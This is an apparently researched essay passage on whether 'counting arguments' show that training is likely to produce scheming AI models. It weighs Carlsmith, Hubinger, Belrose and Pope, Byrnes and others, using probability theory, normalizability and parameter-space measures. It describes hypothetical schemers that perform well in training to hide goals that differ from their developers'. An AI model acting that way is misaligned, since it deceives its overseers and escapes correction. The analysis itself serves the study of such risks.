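The dispute over the argument dates from 2024, when two AI researchers, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks. A network overfits if it does well on the examples it trained on but badly on new ones. The parody runs as follows:

1. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function.
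2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. In this sense, there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalize (do well on new examples).
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

Belrose and Pope say experience has shown that a model with more parameters than data points need not overfit, although many people assumed before deep learning that it would.

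Their main example comes from Caballero and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 possibilities for each number, so there are 100 million possible problems. The answers run from 0 to 19,998. A function from problems to answers can give any of these 19,999 answers to each problem, so there are 19,999 to the power 100 million possible functions, or about 10 to the power 430 million.

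The researchers trained the network on only 992 addition problems. About 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A rough calculation for this report puts it at one in 10 to the power 185 million. The network nevertheless learned to solve problems it had not seen.

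The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can compute more functions and most of those functions are bad. But Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalize better, as long as researchers scale the training settings to match the width. So SGD does not pick at random from the functions that fit the training data.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that real networks can compute the bad functions, in reply to the objection that those functions should not have been counted. The experiment changed the training objective so that it rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would have scored 50% and an ordinary network scored 98.5%. Their parameters were also usually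 close to the ordinary network's. Networks that overfit are therefore possible and lie near the path that SGD takes, but SGD doesn't end up at them unless researchers push it there.

These results are good evidence against a uniform distribution over functions, but weaker evidence about schemers, because they don't show which of two models SGD would favour if both also did well on new examples. A schemer would behave well on any test it took to be part of training.

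### The attack on indifference and on goals

Belrose and Pope think both arguments fail because they depend on the principle of indifference. People find the principle plausible because it works for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. If a die were equally likely to come to rest in any position, it would often end up standing on a corner. The principle also gives every event a probability of one half if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

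The corner example is less damaging than it looks, because the principle does not apply to anyone who has seen a die fall. They have a reason to expect some positions more than others. The problem of how to divide up the possibilities, which the example of Bob's restaurants illustrates, is more serious.

Belrose and Pope then consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle of indifference. Huemer says that if one thing explains another, we should spread probability evenly only over the first. A defender of the counting argument could use this to explain why the parody fails. Suppose a model has a "goal slot" whose contents direct the rest of its reasoning. Its goal would then explain its behaviour, so we could treat goals as equally likely without treating behaviours that way. The functions counted in the overfitting parody are only behaviours, so we would have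 no such reason to treat them as equally likely.

To block this move, Belrose and Pope deny that goals are fundamental. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a model learns many rules of thumb for different situations, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as pursuing a goal. They give several reasons for this:

- A separate goal slot is expensive, because a model would have to keep information that is useful for many possible goals but not for the one it has. Researchers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts.
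- An internal objective need not match what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the safest. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would find odd ones that fool the scorer, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They don't think it would find a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because such a plan doesn't score especially well on the features that separate safe plans from risky ones in the training data.
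- Evolution faces the same supposed problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not make frogs aim at flies and not at small black dots, since a frog that snaps at either gets the same food. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner aim for selection to get right. A frog only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give the spontaneous emergence of scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%, but the two figures are not quite comparable because he assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, which they doubt. Someone could accept his figure for models of that kind and still arrive at a much lower one for AI systems in general, if they think such models are unlikely.

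The argument about goals is the weakest part of their case. Carlsmith points out in a comment under the essay that people have explicit goals that explain what they do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If advanced models reason about explicit goals as people do, they are goal-directed enough to scheme, whatever goals turn out to be at the deepest level. Another commenter noted that people scheme, so anyone arguing that AI systems won't have such goals needs to explain how they differ from people. The hospital planner differs because it can't reason about its own situation.

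### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used counting arguments himself, objected that the parody counts the wrong things. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he imagines some data points that lie on a straight line. If we count programs, those that learn the line can outnumber those that memorize the points, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and a great many ways to memorize the points, since a program that memorizes them can do anything elsewhere. This is because many different programs draw the same line. We can take the shortest one and add as many comments as we like, which are text that has no effect on what the program does.

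Another commenter gave a numerical example. Suppose a network works like a one-megabyte computer file, which has 8 million bits. If a table of the training data takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can take any values, so there are 2⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such files. If a simple one-kilobyte algorithm computes the same function instead, 7,992,000 bits are free, so there are 2⁷'⁹⁹²'⁰⁰⁰ such files. The files with the algorithm therefore outnumber the files with the table by 2³'⁹⁹²'⁰⁰⁰ to one.

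A file might also contain the simple algorithm plus a test that makes the program output nonsense on inputs outside the training data. If the test needs 100 bytes (a figure added here for illustration), there are 2⁸⁰⁰ times fewer files of this kind than files with the algorithm alone. So a count over programs predicts that networks will generalize, and the adding network's success is not evidence against it. A count over parameters makes the same prediction if simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones do.

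Hubinger's reply answers the parody, but it also changes the counting argument. It is no longer enough that schemers can have many different goals. We need to know how many programs or parameter settings produce schemers, which depends on both the goal and how much of the network the scheming itself uses.

Hubinger's opponents answered that they had understood him to be counting functions. In a 2022 talk, he had compared aligned models to Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. A model like Christ has exactly the same goals as God, and he said there was essentially only one way to be such a model. A model like Luther follows the Bible, which it can do in several ways. A model like Pascal can have any goal, as long as it does the right thing to avoid being punished later, so there are a huge number of such models. But if we count parameter settings, there are many models like Christ too,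 since different settings can give the same behaviour. Hubinger said that the talk was a simplified presentation and that he had never believed in counting functions.

The critics also doubted that an argument about computer programs shows much about neural networks. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks. He used the theory of programs to show that the parody relies on bad reasoning about counting. Even if he is right about the parody, that doesn't settle whether schemers make up a large or a small share of the parameter settings that get a high reward.

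### Does the hazy argument survive?

Belrose and Pope extend the parody to the hazy argument. By its reasoning, there seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so we should have given overfitting substantive weight, but we now know that it rarely happens. They say the hazy argument relies on the same indifference reasoning as the strict one, applied to an ill-defined set of "ways".

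Carlsmith accepts that the hazy argument would have given overfitting substantive weight, but he doesn't think this was a mistake before anybody had the evidence. He returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Knowing nothing else, we might expect Bob to have spent his free time at the cinema, and we would be wrong if he likes golf. Carlsmith doesn't see why being wrong about the cinema should make us much less inclined to think Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant.

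Carlsmith asks what the success of deep learning tells us about schemers. For it to be evidence against them, we would have to find a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way in training and afterwards does not obviously qualify, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. A preference for simple functions would explain why networks generalize, but it might also favour schemers, because they can have very simple goals. He would rather see direct evidence about what SGD favours, which he says could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

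He also asks what we should do without indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, a probability of about 1/1,000 for any particular resident seems sensible. Belrose answers that a detective would do better to use whatever information there is about the residents. Spreading the probability evenly can still be useful here because we care about individual people and want to catch the murderer without convicting anyone innocent. We have no similar reason to favor one way of dividing up possible goals. This is a good argument against treating every goal as equally likely, but it doesn't tell us how probable scheming is, so it doesn't support 0.1% either.

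### Restatements since 2025

The counting argument reached a wider audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Its online resources include a short answer to the question of why an AI would steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training," as quoted in a later discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay.

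A critic in that discussion says this answer proves too much, since it would apply equally to image classifiers and chatbots, which often do generalize as their developers want. The critic cites a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A vast number of odd rules would have fitted the new episodes equally well, but the system learned the intended one.

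The critic also describes a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. A guess of about 0.6 for its bias is a good one, because the tosses make values near 0.6 far more probable than the rest. Yet we could argue that any guess will be wrong because almost all possible guesses are wrong. Another commenter replied that a counting argument can weight each possibility by its probability, and that undesirable ways of generalizing would still outnumber the desirable ones on any weighting that seems reasonable. He didn't calculate this for a real network.

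Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the argument by connecting it with simplicity. A list of possible goals that runs "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". A program that specifies only "the goal is" and takes the goal itself from whatever random data comes next is also shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Byrnes thinks these are two ways of making the same point, and that neither implies that networks should overfit. In response to the video game example, he argues that every goal is compatible with good performance only if the model is able to scheme, which a small game-playing system is not. His argument is about powerful future systems, and he assumes that training has already given them the ability to plan and deceive.

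That assumption removes one of the main objections to the counting argument, since we no longer have to ask how likely training is to produce a capable schemer's abilities. But the schemer still has to use those abilities, and Byrnes grants that deception takes more computation than honesty because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. He thinks this evidence against scheming might be infinitesimal, whereas Carlsmith guesses that it outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

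In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong revived the attack on indifference with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

| Way of choosing the chord | Probability that it is longer |
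|---|---|
| Pick both end points at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

The post compares choosing a space of AI goals to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a class of goals may likewise look large or small depending on how we describe the possibilities. The post concludes that we should study the process that selects a model's goals. It doesn't go as far as Belrose and Pope, and accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence.

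In the comments, a defender of counting argued that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals would take up a tiny part of almost any space not designed to favour them. He asked readers to imagine an enormous network with random parameters. Some settings would make it superintelligent, but he thought only a vanishingly small fraction of those would also make it friendly. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs fairly easily.

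Bertrand's paradox does less to undermine counting than the author needs, because its three answers all lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and a defender of counting could accept that much disagreement. The same objection was much more damaging to the fine-tuning argument, where rewriting *K* moved the probability of the life-permitting range from almost nothing to 98%. The defender claims that no natural description of goals would change the probability that much, but he offers the random network as an intuition, not a calculation. He also starts with odds of a friendly outcome of one in a number with thousands of digits, then raises the chance to roughly 50% after training. Almost all of his final estimate therefore comes from his beliefs about training, and very little from the count.

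## Does the normalizability problem arise for AI goals?

No published work appears to apply the normalizability objection to the goal-counting argument. The closest is a remark in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay. Hubinger had said he thought of the argument as counting infinite strings of bits (zeros and ones), which a computer can read as programs. Belrose answered that no normalized probability measure gives equal probability to each infinite string.

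Whether the normalizability problem arises for AI goals depends on what we count. A uniform distribution exists over infinite strings of coin tosses. If we toss a fair coin forever and write down the results, every infinite string has the same probability, zero, and the total probability is still one. But no uniform distribution exists over finite strings if there is no limit on their length, because we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, like tickets in a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same point about any infinite list of hypotheses.

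Other criticisms resemble McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup's complaint that there are infinitely many distributions to choose from. When a commenter claimed that there were many more ways to generalize than to overfit, Belrose asked, "With respect to which measure though?" and noted that there were infinitely many. In a debate about pausing AI development, Belrose also asked how anyone had established a measure on the space of possible minds that wasn't "totally arbitrary".

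### Counting proteins and counting minds

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares predictions of AI doom with a creationist argument about proteins, which are chains of building blocks called amino acids. Creationists count the possible chains, point out that very few of them do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could not have found those few. They cite odds such as one in 10⁷⁷ or one in 10¹⁵⁰.

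Gyges answers that evolution doesn't draw chains at random. Mutations are random, but natural selection removes the harmful ones, so useful changes build up over many generations. Useful proteins also resemble one another. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so small changes can fairly easily turn one into the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks readers to consider all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. Any claim about every such mind has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. Gyges accepts that this kind of reasoning can show that a dangerous mind is possible, but denies that it gives us a reason to expect one. Developers don't draw minds at random, since they train on human data and build on systems they already have.

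The normalizability objection doesn't apply here, because both spaces are finite. There are 20 standard amino acids, so there are about 10¹⁹⁵ possible chains of 150 amino acids, and a uniform distribution gives each a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁵. The problem is instead that no actual process picked chains uniformly at random.

Gyges's comparison works better against Yudkowsky's count than against Carlsmith's, which covers only models that already get a high reward. Suppose that two protein shapes do a job equally well, and that a thousand times as many chains fold into one shape as into the other. Natural selection doesn't favour either, so the number of chains is some reason to expect the commoner shape. (This example is an addition to Gyges's.)

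### Which spaces have a uniform distribution?

The table lists things that a goal-counting argument might count. Its classification is worked out here.

| What we count | How many there are | Does a uniform distribution exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of *n* parameters with *b* bits each | 2^(*bn*) | Yes |
| Settings of *n* parameters that can be any real number | Infinitely many, with infinite volume | No |
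| Functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs | Finitely many | Yes |
| Functions that score every possible world between 0 and 1 | Infinitely many | Yes, but nearly all of them are noise |
| Descriptions of goals, up to a maximum length | Finitely many | Yes, but nearly all are close to the maximum |
| Descriptions of goals, of any finite length | Infinitely many | No |

Carlsmith points out that a network on a real computer has a finite number of possible parameter settings, so we could count them. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 trillion settings, a number with about 4.8 trillion digits. We can give each setting the same probability, and the probabilities will add up to one.

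But we still have to decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Computers usually store parameters in formats that pack values more densely near zero. In one common 16-bit format, where the largest number is 65,504, the range from −1 to 1 gets about 48% of the probability if we treat every available value as equally likely, but about 0.0015% if we spread probability evenly from −65,504 to 65,504.

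If a network's parameters could be any real numbers, their space would have infinite volume, and the proof that rules out a uniform distribution over universes would apply here too. Developers avoid this problem because they have to draw a network's starting parameters from some distribution, such as a bell curve. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* describes a method for estimating how likely parameters drawn from such a distribution are to behave like a given trained network. Researchers move away from the trained network through parameter space in random directions until its behaviour changes, then estimate the probability from the distances. They found that regions where networks generalize badly are smaller than regions where they generalize well.

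This result supports Hubinger's claim that a count over parameters would not predict overfitting. In principle, the same method could compare schemers with non-schemers. But researchers would need to start with a network that schemes, and they would need a behavioural test that distinguishes it from an honest network that does equally well in training.

Functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs are also finite in number, as with the network that learned to add. But a goal could instead be a function that assigns a score to every possible state of the world. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay doubted that sampling evenly from such functions even makes sense without further constraints. If the scores have to lie between 0 and 1, one way is to choose each world's score independently, but then two worlds that differ by a single atom get unrelated scores. Almost every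 goal drawn this way is noise, and wanting gold coins or paperclips is as improbable as any other orderly pattern.

We could also describe each goal by a string of bits. A uniform distribution over these strings exists only if we set a maximum length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so about 99.9% of the strings are within ten bits of the maximum. A randomly chosen string is almost certainly longer than 990 bits if the maximum is 1,000, and longer than 999,990 if the maximum is a million. So the choice of maximum determines what a typical goal is like, just as the upper bound on Pruss's constant *K* determined how probable life was.

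### Programs written by coin tosses

In reply to Belrose, Hubinger said he was applying indifference to the bits, not to the programs. He imagines a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Shorter programs are then more probable.

Carlsmith describes a simple machine of this kind in an essay on his blog, *Hands and Cities*. The machine reads an endless tape on which each symbol is equally likely to be 0, 1 or X, and it treats everything up to the first X as its program. The program 1011X therefore has a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 1/243. There are 2ⁿ programs with *n* digits before the X, with a total probability of 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹. The sum over all lengths is 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + …, which equals one (this report's calculation). The distribution covers infinitely many programs and satisfies all of Kolmogorov's axioms.

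Belrose objected that a rule favouring shorter programs is not an indifference principle, because it relies on substantive assumptions about what is more likely. This fairly describes the weights on programs, even though the symbols on the tape are equally likely. The unequal weights let the total come to one, as in the distribution over the half-line that gave the first unit interval 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. A critic can still ask why this machine should be a guide to what SGD selects.

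This kind of weighting also changes what the argument depends on, as a short calculation, not from Hubinger or Carlsmith, shows. Suppose the goal the developers intended takes *a* bits to specify. A schemer needs *s* bits for the extra reasoning that makes it behave well, and *g* bits for its own goal, which can be anything. Both kinds of model need other bits too, but these cancel.

- A model with the intended goal has a weight of 2⁻ᵃ.
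- A schemer with one particular goal has a weight of 2^−(*s* + *g*).
- There are 2^*g* possible goals for schemers, so all the schemers together have a weight of 2^*g* × 2^−(*s* + *g*), or 2⁻ˢ.

The odds in favour of a schemer are therefore 2^(*a* − *s*) to one, however many goals schemers could have. If *a* is 1,000 and *s* is 800, the odds are 2²⁰⁰ to one in favour of a schemer, and if the two figures are swapped, they are 2²⁰⁰ to one against. Which is more likely depends on whether the intended goal or scheming takes more bits to specify. Steven Byrnes makes the same point informally with the example of a program that takes its goal from whatever random data comes next.

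### One set of goals in two lists

People who make the argument often talk about possible goals without weighting them. The next three results, worked out here, show what goes wrong if there are infinitely many goals and they all count equally. For simplicity, the examples include only "aligned" goals, which the developers would be happy with, and "misaligned" goals, which would make a model scheme.

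Suppose there are infinitely many aligned goals and infinitely many misaligned ones, which is plausible if we distinguish goals finely enough. For example, a model might want gold coins and also care very slightly about having a particular number of them, and there are infinitely many numbers it could care about. We can then number the aligned goals A1, A2, A3 and the misaligned ones M1, M2, M3, and so on.

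If we pair A1 with M1, A2 with M2 and so on, no goals of either kind are left over, so neither kind outnumbers the other in that sense. To say that misaligned goals are more numerous, we need something like a limiting density, which is the share of aligned goals among the first *N* goals on a list as *N* grows. Here are two lists of the same goals:

| List | How it begins | Limiting density of aligned goals |
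|---|---|---|
| One aligned goal, then 999 misaligned ones, repeated forever | A1, M1, M2, …, M999, A2, M1000, … | 0.1% |
| 999 aligned goals, then one misaligned one, repeated forever | A1, A2, …, A999, M1, A1000, … | 99.9% |

Both lists contain every goal exactly once. For example, M999 is 1,000th on one list and 999,000th on the other. By changing how often each kind comes up, we can get any density we like.

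Cosmologists face a similar problem, which Wenmackers (2023) discusses in *Uniform probability in cosmology*. Under some theories of inflation, a rapid early expansion of space, there may be infinitely many "pocket universes". It seems impossible to pick out a uniquely well-motivated measure over them, and Wenmackers connects this difficulty with the paradoxes of uniform probability over an infinite range.

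An advocate could reply that some orders are more natural than others and that we should list the shortest descriptions first. But a description's length depends on the language. In one language, every binary string that starts with ten zeros could describe an aligned goal and every other string a misaligned one. About 0.1% of the long strings would then describe aligned goals. In a second language that swaps the two roles, about 99.9% would. Both languages can express every goal, because there are infinitely many strings of each kind. The advocate can fairly say that these languages are contrived, but then the argument relies on a view about which languages are natural, and we can't get that view from counting alone.

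### Ten aligned goals, or 10¹⁰⁰ of them

An advocate may instead say that aligned goals are finite in number while misaligned ones are not. The word "more" then has a clear meaning, and the limiting density of aligned goals is zero however the goals are ordered. But the density would be zero for any finite number of aligned goals, however large.

Suppose only ten goals are aligned and they come first in the list. They make up 10⁻⁵ of the first million goals and 10⁻¹⁹⁹ of the first 10²⁰⁰. If there are instead 10¹⁰⁰ aligned goals, and they also come first, they make up all of the first million and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first 10²⁰⁰. Both shares approach zero as more of the list is counted.

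Carlsmith's basic worry about misalignment is that developers have to hit "a narrow target". On this count, however, the width of the target makes no difference. A developer who would be happy with any of 10¹⁰⁰ goals has the same limiting chance of success as one who would accept only ten. This parallels the coarse-tuning objection, in which the narrowness of the life-permitting range likewise has no effect on the limit.

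A network with *n* parameters of *b* bits each can have at most 2^(*bn*) settings, so if its parameters determine its goal, it can have only finitely many goals. These goals have a limiting density of zero in an infinite list, so almost every goal on the list is one that no network of that size could have. The infinite list is therefore a poor model of what training might produce, and someone making a prediction about an actual network has good reason to leave it aside.

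### Does training evidence help?

Physicists measuring a constant can start with an improper prior and still end up with an ordinary probability distribution, because values far from the measured one fit the data badly. One might hope that evidence from training would do the same for goals.

Belrose and Pope mention a textbook case in which data does not help in this way, where infinitely many polynomials pass through the same points. For example, the curve *y* = *x* + *cx*(*x* − 1) passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1) whatever the value of *c*. If all values of *c* had equal weight before we saw the two points, they still have equal weight afterwards, and the total is still infinite. A measurement at *x* = 2 would help, because the curve predicts 2 + 2*c* there. If the result was close to 2, *c* would have to be close to zero. (The choice of curve is an addition.)

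A high reward in training is like the points at 0 and 1, because schemers would get it whatever their goals. Suppose we give every misaligned goal the same weight. If schemers are certain to do well in training, observing a high reward multiplies each weight by one. The total weight was infinite before training, so it is still infinite after a million episodes.

Even evidence that counts strongly against each particular schemer can leave their total weight infinite. Suppose that every misaligned goal on an infinite list gets the same weight *w*, and that a schemer with any of these goals has a 1% chance of giving itself away in each episode. The probability that it gets through 1,000 episodes is about 0.00004, but infinitely many weights of 0.00004*w* still add up to infinity. To get a finite total, the evidence would have to rule out all but finitely many of the goals, or make their weights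 shrink fast enough along the list.

An observation like the measurement at *x* = 2 would have to give different results for models with different goals. Researchers might watch a model when it thinks nobody can see it, or find a way to read its goal from its parameters. Such an observation could produce an ordinary distribution over goals, but it might also reveal directly whether the model was a schemer, and then nobody would need the counting argument.

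### What do advocates mean to count?

Most advocates who have specified a space have chosen one that avoids the normalizability problem. Hubinger has said he usually prefers weightings that cap total computation, which leaves only finitely many programs. He would also be happy to count parameter settings, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it effectively. Yudkowsky's trillion bits are a finite limit, although Gyges also quotes him in 2022 on the "unbounded degrees of freedom" in possible goals. The commenter who doubted that we can sample evenly from goals thinks serious versions of the argument never assumed a uniform distribution, because they refer to "complexity" and "bits".

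The objection does not refute these versions, but they lose some of the argument's original intuitive support, because we can't infer from the variety of possible goals how many parameter settings would produce a schemer. In the discussion under the essay, Belrose called it a substantive empirical claim that scheming takes up more of parameter space, and one that could easily be false. Advocates who argue from the number of possible goals to a claim about networks need a further premise to connect the two.

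Carlsmith also mentions a version by Mark Xu, who counts the objectives within a model. A powerful model pursues many objectives, most of them as a means to something else. Xu takes this to suggest that, for any given objective, most models that pursue it do so as a means.

This inference can fail even in a finite space. Suppose that each of 1,000 models has a different final goal, and that all of them pursue the same nine things as means, such as money and power. Nine out of ten pursuits are then pursuits of a means. Yet for each of the 1,000 final goals, the only model that pursues it wants it for its own sake. If doing well in training is one of the nine, all 1,000 models do pursue it as a means, as Xu would expect. But this is because doing well in training is useful for so many goals, and the nine-to-one ratio has nothing to do with it. (The numbers are invented here.)

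### Does the hazy argument need a measure?

In his hazy argument, Carlsmith claims only that there seem to be "lots of ways" to become a schemer. Belrose and Pope think this argument assumes a roughly uniform prior, as the strict one does, but they credit the strict one with at least being precise about the random process.

The hazy argument doesn't need a uniform distribution over goals, however. Someone could give non-schemers a probability of 75% and schemers 25%, then divide that 25% unequally among infinitely many scheming goals, with half of it for the first goal, a quarter for the second and so on. This distribution is normalizable and countably additive, so the impossibility proof does not apply to it.

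It is hard to say what the number of ways to become a schemer contributes to the 25%. The probabilities of mutually exclusive ways can't add up to more than one, so at most 33 of them can each have a probability of 3%. If there are infinitely many, all but a finite number must have probabilities very close to zero. Dividing the same ways more finely also adds nothing to the total. If we divided wanting paperclips into wanting red ones, wanting blue ones and so on, there would be more ways to become a schemer, but the chance of getting one would be the same.

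So "lots of ways" supports a substantive probability only if the ways are distinct and enough of them have non-negligible probability. That requires at least a rough measure. Belrose suggests that "lots of ways to do X" should mean that networks that do X have high measure, which would make it a debatable empirical claim. On this reading, the hazy argument is a guess about a quantity that nobody has measured.

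Carlsmith can accept this and still say that the guess shouldn't be close to zero. But his own example of a model that wants the laboratory's staff to get raises shows how much depends on judgement. He dismisses this possibility, but we could divide the goal into infinitely many versions too, one for every possible size of raise. He would presumably still dismiss it, and rightly, but he would have to judge how probable the whole group is, because the group now has as many members as the scheming goals do.

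## Which replies from the fine-tuning debate carry over to goals?

Defenders of the fine-tuning argument have five main replies to the normalizability objection, and each has a counterpart for goals. Advocates of the goal-counting argument already use some of these counterparts, but nobody in either debate seems to have matched them to the fine-tuning replies.

| Reply about constants | Counterpart for goals | Do the probabilities add up to one? |
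|---|---|---|
| Physical theory limits the range (Barnes) | A network has finitely many parameter settings, and developers choose how to draw the starting ones | Yes |
| Compare only values whose effects physicists can work out (Collins) | Count only goals we can describe | Yes, up to a maximum length |
| Give up countable additivity (Pruss) | Take the limiting share of aligned goals as descriptions get longer | Yes, but infinite sums fail |
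| Use unequal weights | Halve a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description | Yes |
| Without such probabilities, physics would be untestable (Barnes) | Without them, we couldn't reason about new situations | This reply supplies no probabilities |

### A limit nobody disputes

Barnes cut off the range of a constant at the Planck scale, but his critics could answer that this scale limits our theories, not the constants. A similar reply about goals is easier to defend, because a real network has a finite number of possible parameter settings and developers choose the distribution of its starting parameters.

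Belrose accepts this measure. In the discussion under the AI Optimists essay, Belrose said that the correct version of the argument would use the distribution of starting parameters, and would no longer be a counting argument because it wouldn't rely on indifference. Belrose also mentioned a mathematical theory that describes the functions very wide networks compute when their parameters are random. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it was tricky to get from such low-level properties to a high-level one like deception. Belrose had never seen anyone do it.

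An invented example shows what they would need to find out. Suppose each starting parameter comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it has about an 8% chance of lying within 0.1 of zero. A network with the intended goal needs 100 of its parameters to fall in bands this narrow. A schemer needs 100 for everything except its goal, and ten more for its particular goal. A schemer with any one particular goal is then about 10¹¹ times less probable than a network with the intended goal. If there were a million possible schemer goals, each needing ten more parameters, schemers as a group would still be about 100,000 times less probable.

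More goals would raise the schemers' share further, but their variety can at most cancel the penalty for the ten extra parameters. The comparison then depends on how many parameters the intended goal uses and how many scheming uses, and nobody knows either number for a real network. So this reply completely solves the normalizability problem, but it leaves us with a distribution over parameters from which we can't yet infer anything about goals.

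### Counting only the goals we can describe

Collins compared the life-permitting range with the values that physicists can assess. An advocate of the counting argument could similarly count only goals that people can describe. Any limit on the length of the descriptions leaves finitely many goals, which can be weighted equally, but the result depends on the limit.

Suppose a language has 10,000 nouns, and a goal is a list of things to promote, with repeats allowed. Ten of the nouns, such as "helpfulness" and "honesty", name things the developers would be happy with. The table gives the share of acceptable goals under two rules for judging a list.

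| Nouns in the list | Acceptable only if every noun is | Acceptable if at least one noun is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.63 |

An advocate would insist on the stricter rule, with some reason, because a model that wants both helpfulness and paperclips could still be dangerous. But under that rule the probability falls a thousandfold with each noun we add, so the advocate can reach almost any degree of improbability by choosing how many nouns to allow. The probability in Pruss's example also fell as the upper bound on his constant *K* grew.

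We can also describe an unlimited number of goals. Fodor's problem about frogs, which Belrose and Pope discuss, depends on this. A frog might be aiming at flies, little black dots or things that smell like flies, and with some ingenuity we can keep adding to the list. Each new description adds to the count of deviant goals without changing the frog. If the count determined the probability, we could make it arbitrarily unlikely that any animal wants what it seems to want just by thinking of more descriptions.

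Barnes's reply about unrepresentative samples has a counterpart for goals too. People mostly have words for things they care about, so a list of describable goals probably contains too many acceptable ones, yet they are still rare on it. As with the constants, though, there is no true proportion for the sample to overestimate if there are infinitely many equally weighted possibilities.

Leslie's proposal to look only at the local area works better for goals than for the constants, because SGD changes a network in small steps, so some goals are easier to reach than others. Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that counting arguments ignore the path SGD takes, but that his report also covers arguments that take it into account. One of these is that training might produce a schemer because a schemer's goal is the nearest one that gets the highest reward. This argument requires knowing how far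 apart goals are in a network's parameters, which can't be learned from the number of goals in the whole space.

### Giving up countable additivity

Pruss kept equal weights over an infinite range by giving up countable additivity. We could do the same for goals by ordering their descriptions by length and taking the limit of the aligned share as the maximum length grows.

This limit exists for some classes of goals but not others. If the aligned goals are those whose binary descriptions start with five zeros, they make up 1/32 of the strings at every length from five digits up, so the limit is 1/32. If they are those whose descriptions have an even number of digits, there is no limit. The longest strings always make up about half of the total, so the aligned share is about 2/3 whenever the maximum length is even and about 1/3 whenever it is odd. Even when the limit exists, a change of language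 can move it from 0.1% to 99.9%, as happened with the two contrived languages that swapped the roles of aligned and misaligned strings.

Computer scientists have the same trouble with a much clearer question, which is how likely a randomly chosen program is to halt, or eventually stop. Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, by adding up 2^−(length) for every program that halts, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Many people describe Ω as the probability that a random program halts. In *How (not) to Compute the Halting Probability*, Jalilvand, Nikzad and Salehi argue that Ω is not the probability of halting under any infinite discrete measure, meaning any way of spreading weight over an infinite list of programs. They suggest several measures that would define such a probability. Whether a program halts is a definite fact, and we can't say the same of whether a goal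 is aligned, but the share of programs that halt still depends on the measure.

Pruss's reply also fails for goals in a more direct way. Pruss could accept a probability of zero for every finite range of *K*, since we don't know how large *K* might have been. But a network of a given size can have only finitely many goals, so on his reply all of them together have a probability of zero.

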